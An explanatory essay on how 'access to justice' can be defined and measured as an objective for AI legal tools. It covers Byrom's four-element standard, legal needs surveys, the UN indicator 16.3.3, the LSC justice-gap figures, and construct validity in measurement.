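# Specifying Justice as an Objective for AI Systems: Turning Access to Justice into Usable Definitions

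## What does access to justice mean, and what would it be to specify it for an AI system?

Lawyers, courts and governments use "access to justice" to mean people's ability to get legal problems resolved lawfully and fairly, and to obtain what the resolution gives them. The problems are mostly ordinary, such as an eviction, a refused benefit, unpaid wages or a landlord who won't do repairs. Almost everyone who works on the subject wants more access to justice, but they disagree about what it is. The disagreement did limited harm while the phrase was used mainly in speeches and in judgments about particular cases. It matters more now that courts, legal aid bodies and AI developers promise that software will widen access to justice, because engineers can't build, tune or judge a system against that goal until someone defines it precisely.

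Byrom begins her argument in *Computational Law and Access to Justice* with a case that shows how much depends on the choice of definition. Awaab Ishak's parents, refugees from Sudan, rented a housing association flat in England. In 2017 they asked their landlord for help with mould, and the landlord told them to paint over it. The mould was a recurrent problem by the time Awaab was born in 2018. His parents applied for another home in 2019 but did not get one. A health visitor who saw the flat was appalled and wrote to the landlord about the child's health. In June 2020 the parents instructed a solicitor to bring a claim for disrepair, and an inspection confirmed mould in the kitchen and bathroom. The landlord still made no repairs, because its policy was to wait until the case had concluded. By December the mould had reached every room. Awaab died that month, aged two, of a severe respiratory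 condition that the inquest attributed to prolonged exposure to mould.

The family had legal rights. Their barrister at the inquest has since written that the flat clearly met the legal definition of "unfit for human habitation" when it was inspected on 14 July 2020. By then they also had a lawyer, a claim and a finding in their favour. If access to justice is defined as access to lawyers and courts, the family had it.

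### Courts, lawful outcomes, or what people report

That older definition has a long history and is appealing. If the law gives people rights and courts enforce them, the people who lack justice are those who can't get into court or can't afford a lawyer when they do, and the remedy is legal aid, lower fees and simpler procedure. The usual reference point is Mauro Cappelletti and Bryant Garth's 1978 survey of reforms around the world, though their own view was somewhat broader. They treated legal aid for the poor as only the first wave of reform, and they wanted a legal system to produce just results as well as to be open to everybody.

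Rebecca Sandefur, an American sociologist, broke more sharply with the older definition in her 2019 essay "Access to What?". She argues that people need their problems resolved lawfully, and that a lawyer is one of several ways to do that. Sometimes a trained adviser who isn't a lawyer, or a well-designed form, is enough. Lawyers tend instead to describe the problem as a crisis of unmet legal need, meaning that people don't get enough legal help with their legal problems. Sandefur's definition suits AI tools better than the older one because it doesn't favor human professionals. It is also more demanding, because a tool that confidently advises thousands of people doesn't provide access to justice by her definition if they end up with less than the law entitles them to.

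The Hague Institute for Innovation of Law (HiiL) relies mainly on people's own reports to assess access to justice. In national surveys, it asks people what legal problems they have had, what they did about them, whether the problems are now over and whether they think the outcomes were fair.

For the Ishaks, Sandefur's definition and HiiL's both give the right answer, because the problem was not resolved lawfully or in any sense the parents would have recognised. The two definitions disagree in other cases. Suppose one tenant doesn't know that the landlord has to treat the mould, accepts a tin of paint and a small voucher, and tells a survey that the matter ended fairly, while another loses a bad claim after a careful hearing and tells the same survey that it was a disgrace. Sandefur's definition counts the first outcome as a failure and the second as a success, and a measure based purely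 on self-report does the reverse. Both approaches are reasonable. People's sense of fairness depends on what they think they're owed, and a person with an unmet legal need is likely to be wrong about that. But a definition that ignores people's sense of fairness leaves the whole question to those who already know the law.

### Byrom's four elements

English judges have not found the concept easy either. In a 2017 case against the London Borough of Croydon the High Court called it "inherently ambiguous". Byrom's way round this was to stop looking for the best theory and ask what the courts had already held. The occasion was practical. The court service of England and Wales was spending about £1 billion on moving cases online, it had promised to "improve or maintain" access to justice as it did so, and nobody had fixed what would count as keeping the promise. As Byrom (2019), in *Developing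 the Detail*, recounts, 38 experts in law, court administration and evaluation met in two workshops to recommend a standard. What came out was an "irreducible minimum" drawn from case law. Every individual, across the full run of cases and on an equal basis, must be able to reach the formal legal system, an effective hearing, a decision in accordance with the law, and the remedy. (How the court service used these elements is a later subject.)

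The formal legal system includes courts, tribunals, ombudsman schemes and court-annexed mediation. Access to it must be practical and effective, not "theoretical and illusory", a test Byrom takes from *Gudanaviciene* (2014), a Court of Appeal decision about legal aid. A state may set time limits and charge fees if these barriers are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact, and sometimes it must pay for advice or a lawyer. *Children's Rights Alliance for England* (2013) supports the point that the state owes this duty to everyone within its jurisdiction, citizen or not. Access also has what Byrom calls an attitudinal dimension, meaning that a change that deters people from claiming can breach the right even if they are still allowed to claim. For this she relies on *UNISON* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down the government's fees for employment tribunal claims.

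At an effective hearing, a person can put their case and the decision-maker can understand it. Courts have recognised a requirement for representation and legal aid where the law or the facts are too complicated for a person to manage alone. Byrom cites *Howard League* (2017), a case about prisoners, and notes that an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge leads the questioning, doesn't necessarily remove this need. Each side must also have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without an unfair disadvantage ("equality of arms"), so the court may have to supply an interpreter or make adjustments for a disabled party. Finally, the decision-maker should be able to understand what they are told. *Kiarie and Byndloss* (2017) shows why this needs stating, since the Supreme Court had to consider people appealing from abroad, by video link, against their deportation.

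The decision must also follow the law. Byrom argues on constitutional grounds that people have a right to reach a court so that it can settle their dispute according to the rights the legislature has prescribed, and that courts owe their legitimacy to showing that they apply that law correctly to the facts. She traces the idea from Magna Carta through Coke, Blackstone and Bentham to the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A body that heard everyone patiently but always ruled halfway between the parties' positions would not meet this requirement.

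Byrom has weaker English authority for the remedy. She again relies on *UNISON*, where the Supreme Court held that the state can violate the right by making it "futile or irrational to bring a claim". The judges were considering fees, but Byrom extends their reasoning to enforcement. People deciding whether to sue will consider whether they would ever receive the money, so a state that doesn't enforce judgments also makes claiming irrational. This is an inference, though a good one. European human rights law supports the same conclusion more directly, because in *Hornsby v Greece* (1997) the European Court of Human Rights treated the execution of a judgment as an integral part of the trial.

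Byrom insists that the four elements are indivisible, so a gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. If more people enter the formal legal system, access to justice has not improved unless more people also get lawful decisions and the outcomes of those decisions. Access must also be "on an equal basis", so a court would fail if it served fluent English speakers perfectly but lost everyone else at the first online form. This is a strict standard for software developers, who Byrom complains have built tools for fragments of the process without asking what happens to the right as a whole. On her definition, showing that an assistant fills in forms well isn't enough to show that it has improved access to justice.

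The Ishaks got only as far as the first element. They never had a hearing, a decision or a repair. Worse, the family's use of the legal system became the landlord's reason for doing nothing, because the landlord held off repairs while a claim was open. A count of disrepair claims that summer would still have included theirs.

### The objection that this starts too late

The four elements barely apply to the three years before the solicitor became involved. From 2017 the family had a problem and a right, but the landlord ignored both, and no court was involved yet.

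In *Improving civil justice reform*, a policy brief for the Nuffield Foundation (a British charity that funds social research), Sorabji (2026) bases a general criticism on gaps like these. He argues that England and Wales take "too narrow and legalistic an approach", which equates access to justice with access to the court. He wants a definition with three parts. Preventative justice is access to the advice and information that help people keep their affairs within the law, so that fewer disputes arise. Consensual justice is access to ways of settling disputes by agreement. Adjudicative justice is access to advice, representation, courts, judgments and enforcement. A reformer using this definition would also have to address the reasons people never reach a lawyer, which Sorabji says include poverty, isolation, poor literacy, mental illness, digital poverty and distrust of the system.

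Sorabji's evidence is the record of four official reviews of civil justice between 1988 and 2015, all meant to reduce cost, delay and complexity in the courts. Government and the judiciary carried out most of what the first three recommended, but there was no lasting improvement in access to justice. In his full report, he concludes that the reviews were wrong to focus on the courts, since most people with an unmet legal need don't even seek advice.

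This suggests that the definition was at fault, but doesn't show it. The same report says that part of the reviews' work was undone by changes to litigation funding in 1999 and deep cuts to legal aid after 2012, both made separately from the reviews. It also criticizes the reviews' largely anecdotal evidence and the lack of a permanent body to carry reform through. Any of these problems could have made a review fail even if its definition was good.

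Sorabji's criticism is aimed at the official reviews and applies to Byrom less than it might seem. His adjudicative justice covers nearly the same ground as her four elements, including enforcement, so his definition mostly contains hers and adds to it. Her 2019 standard also had a limited purpose. Byrom confined the recommendations to the part of the system that the court service controlled, and she named court fees, cuts to legal aid and poor public understanding of the law as outside influences. A standard for evaluating a court programme can reasonably begin at the court, but this becomes a problem when someone uses it for another purpose, such as judging a chatbot that people consult in the week they first notice the mould. Sorabji's definition suits the chatbot better but is harder to test against, partly because no case law establishes what adequate preventative justice would be, and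 partly because a dispute prevented by good advice leaves no case file.

### How the definition changes the number

Byrom cites an estimate that 5.1 billion people, about two-thirds of the world's population, lack meaningful access to justice. The figure comes from *Justice for All*, a 2019 report by the Task Force on Justice, an international group of officials and experts. The report also includes a figure of 1.5 billion, which is not a competing estimate.

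The 1.5 billion are people with a justice problem they can't resolve, either victims of crime who have had no redress or people stuck in a civil or administrative dispute. To reach 5.1 billion, the Task Force added two other groups. About 4.5 billion people have no legal identity, no papers for their home or land, or no formal employment, which leaves them outside the law's ordinary protections whether or not they are in a dispute. Roughly 250 million live in conditions of extreme injustice, such as slavery or statelessness. The three groups sum to about 6.25 billion, but many people belong to more than one, and the Task Force counted each person once.

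A woman who farms land without holding title to it, and whose use of it nobody has yet disputed, is one of the 5.1 billion but not one of the 1.5 billion. Whether she lacks access to justice depends on the definition, and better surveys cannot settle it. The definition also determines what to build. An assistant that explains how to bring a claim might help the 1.5 billion, but it would not help her, because she needs a land registry.

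The same thing happens within a single country. Sorabji reports that two-thirds of the population of England and Wales don't know how to get legal advice, and that 3.6 million people a year have an unmet legal need concerning a dispute. With a population of roughly 60 million, the first group is about 40 million people. It includes people who may never need legal advice, whereas the second includes only people who already have a dispute, so a minister could accurately quote either figure depending on whether they wanted the problem to look large or small.

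### From a definition to a specification

Even a settled definition of access to justice would still have to be turned into a specification, which is an explicit statement of what a system should achieve, in a form that people can build to or test against. A housing charity that wants an AI assistant for tenants in the Ishaks' position might specify that every tenant whose home is unfit for habitation should obtain the repairs that the law requires, within a reasonable time, whatever language the tenant speaks. That is much more definite than "widen access to justice", but people could still disagree about much of it, including what counts as a reasonable time.

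The engineers can't train a model directly on repaired homes, so they choose an objective, the quantity that people train, select or manage a system to increase or reduce. Here it might be the score that housing lawyers give to the assistant's answers. That score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. The charity might also phone its users after three months and record how many have had the repairs done. That number would be an indicator, a single recorded measure that people take as evidence about one part of a goal, here the remedy.

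The same number can be an indicator, a proxy or an objective, depending mostly on what people do with it. The number of claims that tenants issue is fair evidence about Byrom's first element, and using it as an indicator of that element is harmless. A politician who cites it as proof that access to justice has improved is using it as a proxy for all four elements. If a court manager's budget depends on raising it, it has become an objective.

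A definition can enter an AI system at three points, and different people tend to control each one. The first is the training target. Developers of language models have people, or other models, grade answers against written guidance, and then adjust the model towards the answers that score well. Whoever writes the guidance is deciding what good legal help looks like, even if they think they are writing about tone and caution. The documents behind the training target include usage policies, "constitutions" and model specifications. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies write these themselves, with little input from the public.

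An institution can also define access to justice through the test it uses to choose or approve a system. For the English court programme, which concerned digital services generally rather than AI in particular, the senior judiciary proposed six criteria that the service would test each project against before adopting it. The first was to ensure that justice is accessible to those who need it.

The remaining point of entry is the management target of the body that runs the system. An advice service can buy a carefully trained assistant, test it properly, and then instruct its staff to close each enquiry in ten minutes, so a good definition at one point of entry doesn't protect the other two. The court programme also had management targets. According to National Audit Office figures cited by Byrom, the court service expected that by March 2023 it would employ 5,000 fewer full-time staff, hold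 2.4 million fewer cases a year in physical courtrooms, and spend £265 million less a year. An official could easily have checked whether these targets were met, but they don't mention justice. The judges' first criterion expresses the right aim but has no measure, so the official would have had to decide what it meant before checking it.

### Judges as the hard case

A system that decides cases, rather than advising on them, raises the problem of specification most directly. In *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023) consider AI that could match or surpass human judges. They ask how anyone could get such a system to conform to goals and values in general, reliably enough to let it into a legal system, and deliberately set aside whether it ought to be fair or non-discriminatory. Borrowing from AI safety research, they divide the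 problem of getting it to conform into specification, meaning what the system should do, and assurance, meaning how people could know that it is doing it and intervene if it isn't.

Ross, Egler and Bastian (2023) set out the argument for specification in *Philosophical Dimensions of the Trial*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried the paper by Winter et al. Lawyers and philosophers broadly agree on the values that should guide a judiciary: procedural fairness, equality, equal treatment under the law, and public trust in the courts. The legislature, the executive and public opinion presumably also have some legitimate influence on what the law is. But these values conflict, and the literature doesn't specify what a system should do when they do. A system built only on the list will still have to resolve the conflicts, and its decisions may be morally, politically or legally bad.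 Winter et al. therefore call for clear guidelines on conflicts between judicial values as a higher priority than more lists of values.

One could reply that human judges have no such guidelines either. They weigh a fair hearing against a quick one case by case, and the legal system still functions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the theory of judging and AI alignment have the same basic structure, in that both try to shape the future decisions of powerful actors by specifying and interpreting language. If that's right, incomplete specification is normal in law, and demanding rules that settle every conflict in advance means demanding more than any legal system has produced.

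The reply is a good argument against hoping for a complete specification, but it is less convincing as reassurance. A judge who strikes a poor balance does so in one courtroom, gives reasons, and faces an appeal, and another judge may well decide differently. A single system deciding every small claim in a country would repeat the same unexamined balance in all of them. Lawyers can tolerate gaps in the rules because of the institutions around judges, and AI systems would need some counterpart to those institutions.

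Assurance is supposed to be that counterpart. Ross and colleagues list four mechanisms from the paper. Verifiability is the ability to assess how far a system's development and deployment align with judicial values. Transparency and interpretability concern people's ability to understand how the system operates and reaches its decisions. Interruptibility is the ability to stop the system or change what it does. Winter and his co-authors regard all four as necessary, whichever values a society picks. This is attractive in a field that can't agree on a definition of justice, because engineers and auditors could start work while the argument continues.

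Understanding an AI system or switching it off may not require a settled definition of access to justice, but verifying it does, because an auditor needs something to verify it against. An artificial judge also acts only at the hearing and the decision, which are two of Byrom's four elements of access to justice. An auditor who took access to justice to mean a prompt and lawful ruling could inspect such a system thoroughly and correctly find that it met its specification, even if a landlord ignored the judgment against it and left mould on the wall.

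## Why can access to justice not simply be written down as a number?

The auditor could set a tougher test by counting how many of all the people with a legal problem end up with what the law entitles them to. The ignored judgment and the mouldy wall would then count as failures. This aim is hard to fault but also hard to measure, because nobody keeps a list of people with legal problems, few institutions record what those people end up with, and lawyers often disagree about what the law entitles them to.

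Social scientists face the same difficulty when they study intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social science methods to computing. They use "construct" to mean an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer a construct from what they can observe, which always requires assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms attributed to unfair software come from a gap between the construct and the quantity that stands in for it, which developers overlook because they treat the two as the same. Access to justice is also a construct, so any number for it will be a stand-in.

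Jacobs and Wallach judge a measure by its reliability and its construct validity. A reliable measure gives the same answer when the thing it measures hasn't changed. The income measure used for Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, was unreliable. The software added up the wages a claimant received during a one-month window, which opened on the day they made the claim. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall inside one window. The claimant would then appear to earn £2,000 a month and would lose benefit. Jacobs and Wallach, who take the case from Human Rights Watch, point out that the developers might have caught the error by checking whether a person's calculated income changed with the window's start date.

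Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it claims to measure. Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven aspects. Suppose a ministry measures access to justice by the number of disrepair claims tenants issue each year. The figure has some face validity, meaning only that it looks plausible. It has poor content validity because it covers only entry to the legal system, not the whole construct. Convergent validity is agreement with other, already validated measures. The number of claims probably rises and falls with the number of hearings, but this is weak support because both figures leave out the same people. The measure lacks discriminant validity if it has picked up something else. For example, claims might be rising because the housing is getting worse.

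The other three aspects concern what people can do with the measure. It has predictive validity if it helps to predict related facts that weren't used to calculate it, such as the state of repair of rented homes. It has hypothesis validity if it agrees with what researchers have other reasons to believe, for example that cuts to legal aid reduce access. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measure, which many engineers wouldn't consider a property of the measure itself.

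Some AI research uses these ideas, but they have had limited influence on practice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used to judge other systems' output, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation.

### What court records leave out

Courts have the most data about legal problems, so a developer would naturally start with their records, but these leave out people who never reach a court. This omission can do more harm than an ordinary gap in the data. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health-care models that were meant to select the patients with the greatest needs for extra support, and that used the cost of care as a proxy for need. But a patient who can't get to a doctor costs less than an equally ill patient who can. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed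 one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health.

A legal aid body that sent its money to the towns with the most housing claims would be mistaking claims for need. *Where has my justice gone?* (Byrom, 2024) describes "advice deserts" across whole areas of England and Wales, where cuts have closed the organisations that used to help people. People in these areas might well bring few claims, and a model trained on court records would learn that they had little need.

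The records are also incomplete, even for people who reach a court. Byrom reports that the courts' case management systems in England and Wales make it impossible to follow a person from claim to outcome. They hold data about cases, whereas access to justice is something that people have or lack. If a woman unlawfully loses her job, falls into debt and then faces eviction, she may appear as three unconnected cases, and nobody could tell from the records that prompt payment from her employer might have prevented the debt and eviction cases. During the pandemic the government introduced measures to protect tenants but collected almost no data on whether they worked. Journalists had to establish basic facts by hand, such as how many tenants attended their own eviction hearings.

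Byrom cites an estimate that on average 3% of the civil cases issued between 2000 and 2018 went to trial. Most of the rest settled, and there is little public information about the terms. A settlement may give a tenant everything the law would have given her, or only a small part, which she accepted because she had run out of money, and no one can tell which from the court's records.

Data on a case usually ends at judgment. According to Resolution Foundation research cited by Byrom, only half of the workers who won employment tribunal claims in 2013 received the full amount, and a third received nothing. A count of successful claims would include all of these workers, whether or not they were paid. Employment tribunals are unusual because someone asked whether winners were paid, and Byrom's 2024 report still lists the scale of non-compliance with court orders among the things nobody has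 the data to establish.

Even if a government fixed all this and followed every person to the end, it still wouldn't know how much of the result was due to the court, the lawyer or the software, because nobody sees how the same case would have ended without them. *Fair Shares?*, a 2021 study of divorce by Hitchings and colleagues that Byrom cites, found that couples who settled their finances without a lawyer were more likely to deal inadequately with pensions. Lack of advice may be the reason, but people with large pensions also have more cause to hire a lawyer, and they might have paid the pension more attention anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need similar couples who differed only in whether they had advice, perhaps because an advice scheme with too few places allocated them by lottery.

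The same problem affects any claim that an AI assistant "resolved" a dispute. If 60% of the tenants who use it get their repairs done, the assistant may have helped many of them, or it may attract confident tenants with cooperative landlords, who would have got the repairs done anyway.

### Four stages in an invented example

Suppose the records were perfect. Somebody would still have to combine the parts of access to justice into one number, and the way they did it could decide which policy looked best. The figures in this example are invented. A thousand people each have a good legal claim, and they have to pass through the four elements of Byrom's definition in turn. A share *a* of them enter the formal legal system. Of those, a share *h* get an effective hearing, a share *d* of those get a lawful decision, and a share *r* of those get the remedy. The number who obtain their rights is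 therefore

N = 1000 × a × h × d × r.

At the start the shares are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, so 54 people obtain their rights.

In the first case, the court opens an online portal but hires no more judges or advisers. Twice as many people enter, but many of the new claimants can't present their cases properly, decisions get slightly worse, and the enforcement officers fall behind. In the second case, an advice service screens out hard cases before they reach the court. Half as many people enter, and those who do are easy to help.

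| | Start | Case one: entry doubles | Case two: hard cases screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the system | 200 (a = 0.2) | 400 (a = 0.4) | 100 (a = 0.1) |
| Get an effective hearing | 120 (h = 0.6) | 140 (h = 0.35) | 90 (h = 0.9) |
| Get a lawful decision | 108 (d = 0.9) | 112 (d = 0.8) | 81 (d = 0.9) |
| Obtain the remedy | 54 (r = 0.5) | about 45 (r = 0.4) | about 41 (r = 0.5) |
| Average of the four shares | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
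| Average with 60% of the weight on entry | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

In case one, more people enter, more get an effective hearing, and more get a lawful decision. A court that published these three counts could report an improvement on each. The only count that falls is the last one, which is not among these three. The employment tribunal research suggests that it is also the count courts are least likely to have.

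Case two is worst for the people with claims but has the best average, because three of the four shares describe only the people whom the service let through. The last row gives entry 60% of the weight and splits the rest equally among the other three elements, which puts case one first. A minister who cared mainly about opening up the courts might choose similar weights. So each of the three cases ranks first under one of the three methods, though the facts stay the same. Jacobs and Wallach would call this a question of structural validity, a part of content validity that concerns whether a measure combines its ingredients the way they combine in reality.

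Multiplication fits Byrom's view that the four elements are indivisible, though she doesn't give a formula. If any share is zero, nobody obtains their rights, however good the others are. But multiplying still gives the elements different weights. From the starting point, one more percentage point on entry adds 2.7 people to the total, while one more point on lawful decisions adds only 0.6. This is a reason to spend the money on entry only if the other shares stay the same, and in case one they didn't.

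The total also doesn't show which groups the 54 people come from. If half of the thousand speak fluent English and half don't, the 54 might include 27 from each group, or 50 fluent speakers and 4 others. These are very different courts by Byrom's equal-basis test. Reporting the groups separately would require knowing who belongs to which. Byrom reports that when the UK government's Race Disparity Unit audited the justice system, it could give ethnicity data for only one tribunal, from 2007 and 2012.

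The model leaves out a lot, most importantly lawful settlement outside court. Suppose that in case two the service sends the 100 people it has turned away to a good adviser, who gets 30 of them what they are legally owed without a claim. The total rises to about 70, which is better than the start, and the screening now looks like sensible triage. The model also assumes that every claim is a good one, but some people should lose, and a person who loses after a fair hearing has had access to justice even though they get no remedy. It counts a lost deposit the same as a lost home, and it leaves out repairs that a landlord makes because a neighbouring landlord's tenant sued.

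### Asking people instead of courts

Researchers use legal needs surveys to try to reach people who are missing from court records. They have carried out more than 250 of these surveys in 110 countries and jurisdictions over about 30 years, according to the American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025). Interviewers describe events rather than starting by asking people whether they have had a legal problem, because most people don't think of their problems as legal. In the American Bar Association's survey of 1992 experiences, for example, lawyers listed 67 household circumstances that raised legal issues, and interviewers asked whether each had happened.

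The survey then needs a rule for which events count as needs. The American Bar Foundation distinguishes justiciable events, legal needs and cases. A justiciable event is something that the law regulates or could resolve, whether or not the person realises it. A legal need is a justiciable event that takes legal expertise to resolve, even if that expertise is the person's own or a friend's. A case is an event that a lawyer, court or other part of the formal system has taken on. Cases are a small proportion of events, so court records are a poor guide to need.

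The number also depends on whether the survey asks about the whole household or only the person answering, since people know less about their relatives' problems than their own. It depends too on whether the survey counts every problem or only serious ones. A Legal Services Corporation (2022) survey found that 74% of low-income US households had at least one civil legal problem in a year. The same survey found that 38% of low-income adults had personally had a problem that affected them substantially.

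The United Nations has tried to reduce access to justice to four questions. Its Sustainable Development Goals, adopted by governments in 2015, include a target of equal access to justice for all. According to AfricLaw's *On Indicator 16.3.3 of SDG 16.3* (2021), officials at first thought civil justice too complex to include, so the original indicators covered only crime reporting and detainees. In March 2020 the UN Statistical Commission added indicator 16.3.3, the proportion of people with a dispute in the past two years who "accessed a formal or informal dispute resolution mechanism". Malta's National Statistics Office (2023) gives the same wording from a later update.

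The UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and the OECD are responsible for the indicator. Under their *SDG indicator metadata* (2021), interviewers ask whether a person has had a dispute, what the most recent one was, whether they used a mechanism to resolve it and, if not, why not. People who did not need a mechanism, because the dispute was simple or they settled it directly with the other side, count as "voluntarily self-excluded" and are left out of the calculation. The indicator is the percentage of the remaining people with a dispute who used a mechanism.

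That subtraction can change the result considerably. Suppose 1,000 people have disputes, 400 use a mechanism, and 350 of the others tell the interviewer they didn't need one. The indicator is 400 out of 650, or about 62%. If 100 of the 350 had in fact accepted a bad deal because they didn't know their rights, the right figure would be 400 out of 750, or about 53%. The tenant who took a tin of paint and a voucher for her mould would be in this group, and the calculation leaves her out because she settled directly. The Ishaks would very probably have counted as a success, because they had a solicitor and a claim.

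The three agencies acknowledge that the indicator focuses on one step, the accessibility of institutions, which they list alongside other things people need, such as information and fair treatment. It is a reasonable indicator of whether people reach an institution, and it is broader than court records because it includes community leaders, government offices and complaints procedures. But a government could raise it by opening a complaints office that rejects every complaint.

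### How 92% of problems came to lack enough legal help

The most quoted American figure is that low-income people get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affect them. It comes from a survey that NORC at the University of Chicago ran for the Legal Services Corporation in late 2021. The survey included 2,003 adults with household incomes at or below 125% of the federal poverty level. A problem counted as substantial if the respondent said it had affected them "very much" or "severely".

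The Legal Services Corporation's *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help*, a chapter of the study, calculates the gap as the share of problems for which people either sought no legal help or sought it but didn't get as much as they needed. People sought legal help for 25% of their substantial problems and didn't get enough for 66% of those. The gap is therefore 75% plus 66% of 25%, or about 92%.

More than four-fifths of the gap therefore consists of problems for which nobody sought legal help. The formula counts all of these as unmet, including any that people sorted out competently on their own. The UN indicator instead excludes people who say they didn't need help. If the Legal Services Corporation had excluded a third of the problems for which people sought no help, its figure would have been about 89%, so excluding a moderate share of them changes the headline figure only slightly. Excluding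 all of them would have given 66%, which is the better measure of how often people seek legal help and don't get enough.

There are good reasons to count many of the problems that people left without legal help. For 74% of their problems, respondents either thought that a lawyer couldn't help or weren't sure. Among people who had left at least one problem without legal help, 46% gave cost as a reason. These are failures of access by almost anyone's definition, but the survey can't cleanly separate them from cases in which a person wrote a firm letter and got the money back.

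The bigger limitation is that the 92% measures legal help rather than results. A person who had plenty of legal help but lost her home unlawfully does not add to the gap, while a person who got everything the law gave her with a trade union's help might. Sandefur's definition of access to justice concerns lawful resolution, so by that definition the measure misclassifies both people. The measure suits the Legal Services Corporation, which funds lawyers and defines the justice gap as the difference between legal needs and the resources available to meet them. It would be a poor objective for an AI assistant, which could close the gap by giving everyone legal help that they found sufficient, whether or not it was good.

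The same study contains a second measure of the gap. For four weeks in October 2021, the legal aid organisations that the corporation funds recorded every eligible request and whether they could meet it. They could give no help, or not enough help, with 71% of these problems. This figure is lower than the first partly because it covers only people who asked these organisations for help.

Comparing figures over time is also difficult. The 86% in the corporation's 2017 study covered problems with any degree of impact, so it is closer in definition to the newer survey's 93% for all problems than to its 92% for substantial problems. The apparent rise from 86% to 92% is therefore not good evidence that things got worse, and the corporation warns against comparing precise figures because the surveys' designs differ. The Legal Services Corporation's press release on the results, *Low-Income Americans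 Face Immense Justice Gap*, also blurs the definitions. It follows the 92% for substantial problems with the sentence "These problems are widespread", but supports that sentence with the 74% of households that had a problem of any kind.

The survey also shows how an average can hide the people who are worst off. For substantial problems, the full report, *The Justice Gap* (Legal Services Corporation, 2022), gives a gap of 92% for low-income people and 78% for people with incomes at least four times the poverty level. Across all problems, the figures are 93% and 90%. The two groups look more alike here because minor problems are numerous and nearly everyone deals with them without a lawyer.

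The figures also suggest that income matters much more after people ask for legal help than before. The richer group sought legal help for 32% of its substantial problems, modestly more than the poorer group's 25%. But the richer group's total gap of 78% implies that richer people who sought help failed to get enough only about 31% of the time, compared with 66% for poorer people. The 31% is rough because the richer group reported only 320 substantial problems and sought legal help for about a hundred of them.

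### The limits of self-report

Surveys depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to say. The agencies behind the UN indicator warn that individuals and societies differ in what they regard as a dispute. Asking about a longer period catches more problems but is harder on people's memory, and people also misdate events, which survey researchers call telescoping. The Legal Services Corporation asks about one year, the UN indicator covers two, and the American Bar Foundation recommends three, because problems with government benefits and similar matters can take that long to resolve. The UNDP, UNODC and OECD metadata cite an experiment in which extending the period from one year to three had only a fairly modest effect on how many problems people reported. This may mean that people forget a great deal, or that long-running problems fall within both periods.

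More interviews won't necessarily fix these errors. In Jacobs and Wallach's simplest equation, a measurement equals the true value plus an error. If the errors are random and average out to zero, the average of a large enough sample will be close to the true average. But if the errors for some group tend to go in one direction, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. They give the example of dating websites, where men and women both exaggerate their height. Men do so more often and by more, so the average difference in reported height is too large.

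Something similar could easily happen with justice. If people with little experience of lawyers expect less legal help, they will report smaller gaps than better-informed people who got the same service, and the survey will make the system look fairer than it is. The system could also look less fair than it is, because someone who expects unfairness may see it in a correct decision. In the American survey, only 28% of low-income respondents agreed that the civil legal system treats people like them fairly, against 45% of the richest group. Researchers could check for these errors by having lawyers review the papers in a sample of the reported cases, but that would be expensive, and many of the people who matter most have no papers to review.

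### Disagreement that better data won't settle

Even if a survey found out exactly what happened to everyone, people would still disagree about which outcomes were just. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. They argue that technical disputes about how to measure fairness are often really disputes about values.

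Their main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues objected that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that among defendants with a high score, the probability of reoffending was the same for both groups. Both claims could be true at once. Other researchers then proved that if the two groups reoffend at different rates, a system like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards. So a court has to choose between them, and a more accurate measure of either won't make the choice. (COMPAS also measured reoffending by new arrests, so what it recorded depended partly on whom the police arrested.)

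A similar dispute exists in civil justice. The Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, has written that in small claims the parties often want "a swift, cost-free resolution" without caring much whether the result is robust. Byrom objects that a swift resolution may leave people without what the law entitles them to. Suppose a tenant with a claim for £300 takes £150 today. The judge and Byrom could agree on every fact of her case and still score it differently, because he could count it as a good outcome while Byrom would count her as £150 short.

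Jacobs and Wallach ask whoever builds a measure of a contested construct to state which understanding of it the measure represents. They don't conclude that people should stop measuring such constructs. Their advice is useful for developers of legal AI and takes little effort to follow. Readers are more likely to ask the right questions about a score labelled "share of users who got repairs within three months" than about the same score labelled "justice". But a public body would still have to decide which understanding of justice to adopt.

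### A justice score for language models

*Can Justice be a measurable value for AI?*, a 2023 position paper by Marassi, Patwardhan and Gargiulo, proposes measuring justice directly, as a property of language models. It starts from the capability approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, which judges a society by what people can actually do with their resources. In the paper's example, a blind person who has a computer but no screen reader still can't use the internet.

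From this they derive five values for a model and pair each with a principle: transparency with freedom, fairness of treatment with equality of opportunity, accessibility with human dignity, equity in access with social inclusion, and long-term utility with sustainability. For each value, an evaluator would explain why it matters, choose a metric, measure the model and assign a score. A graph would then show the scores side by side. The paper reports no measurements.

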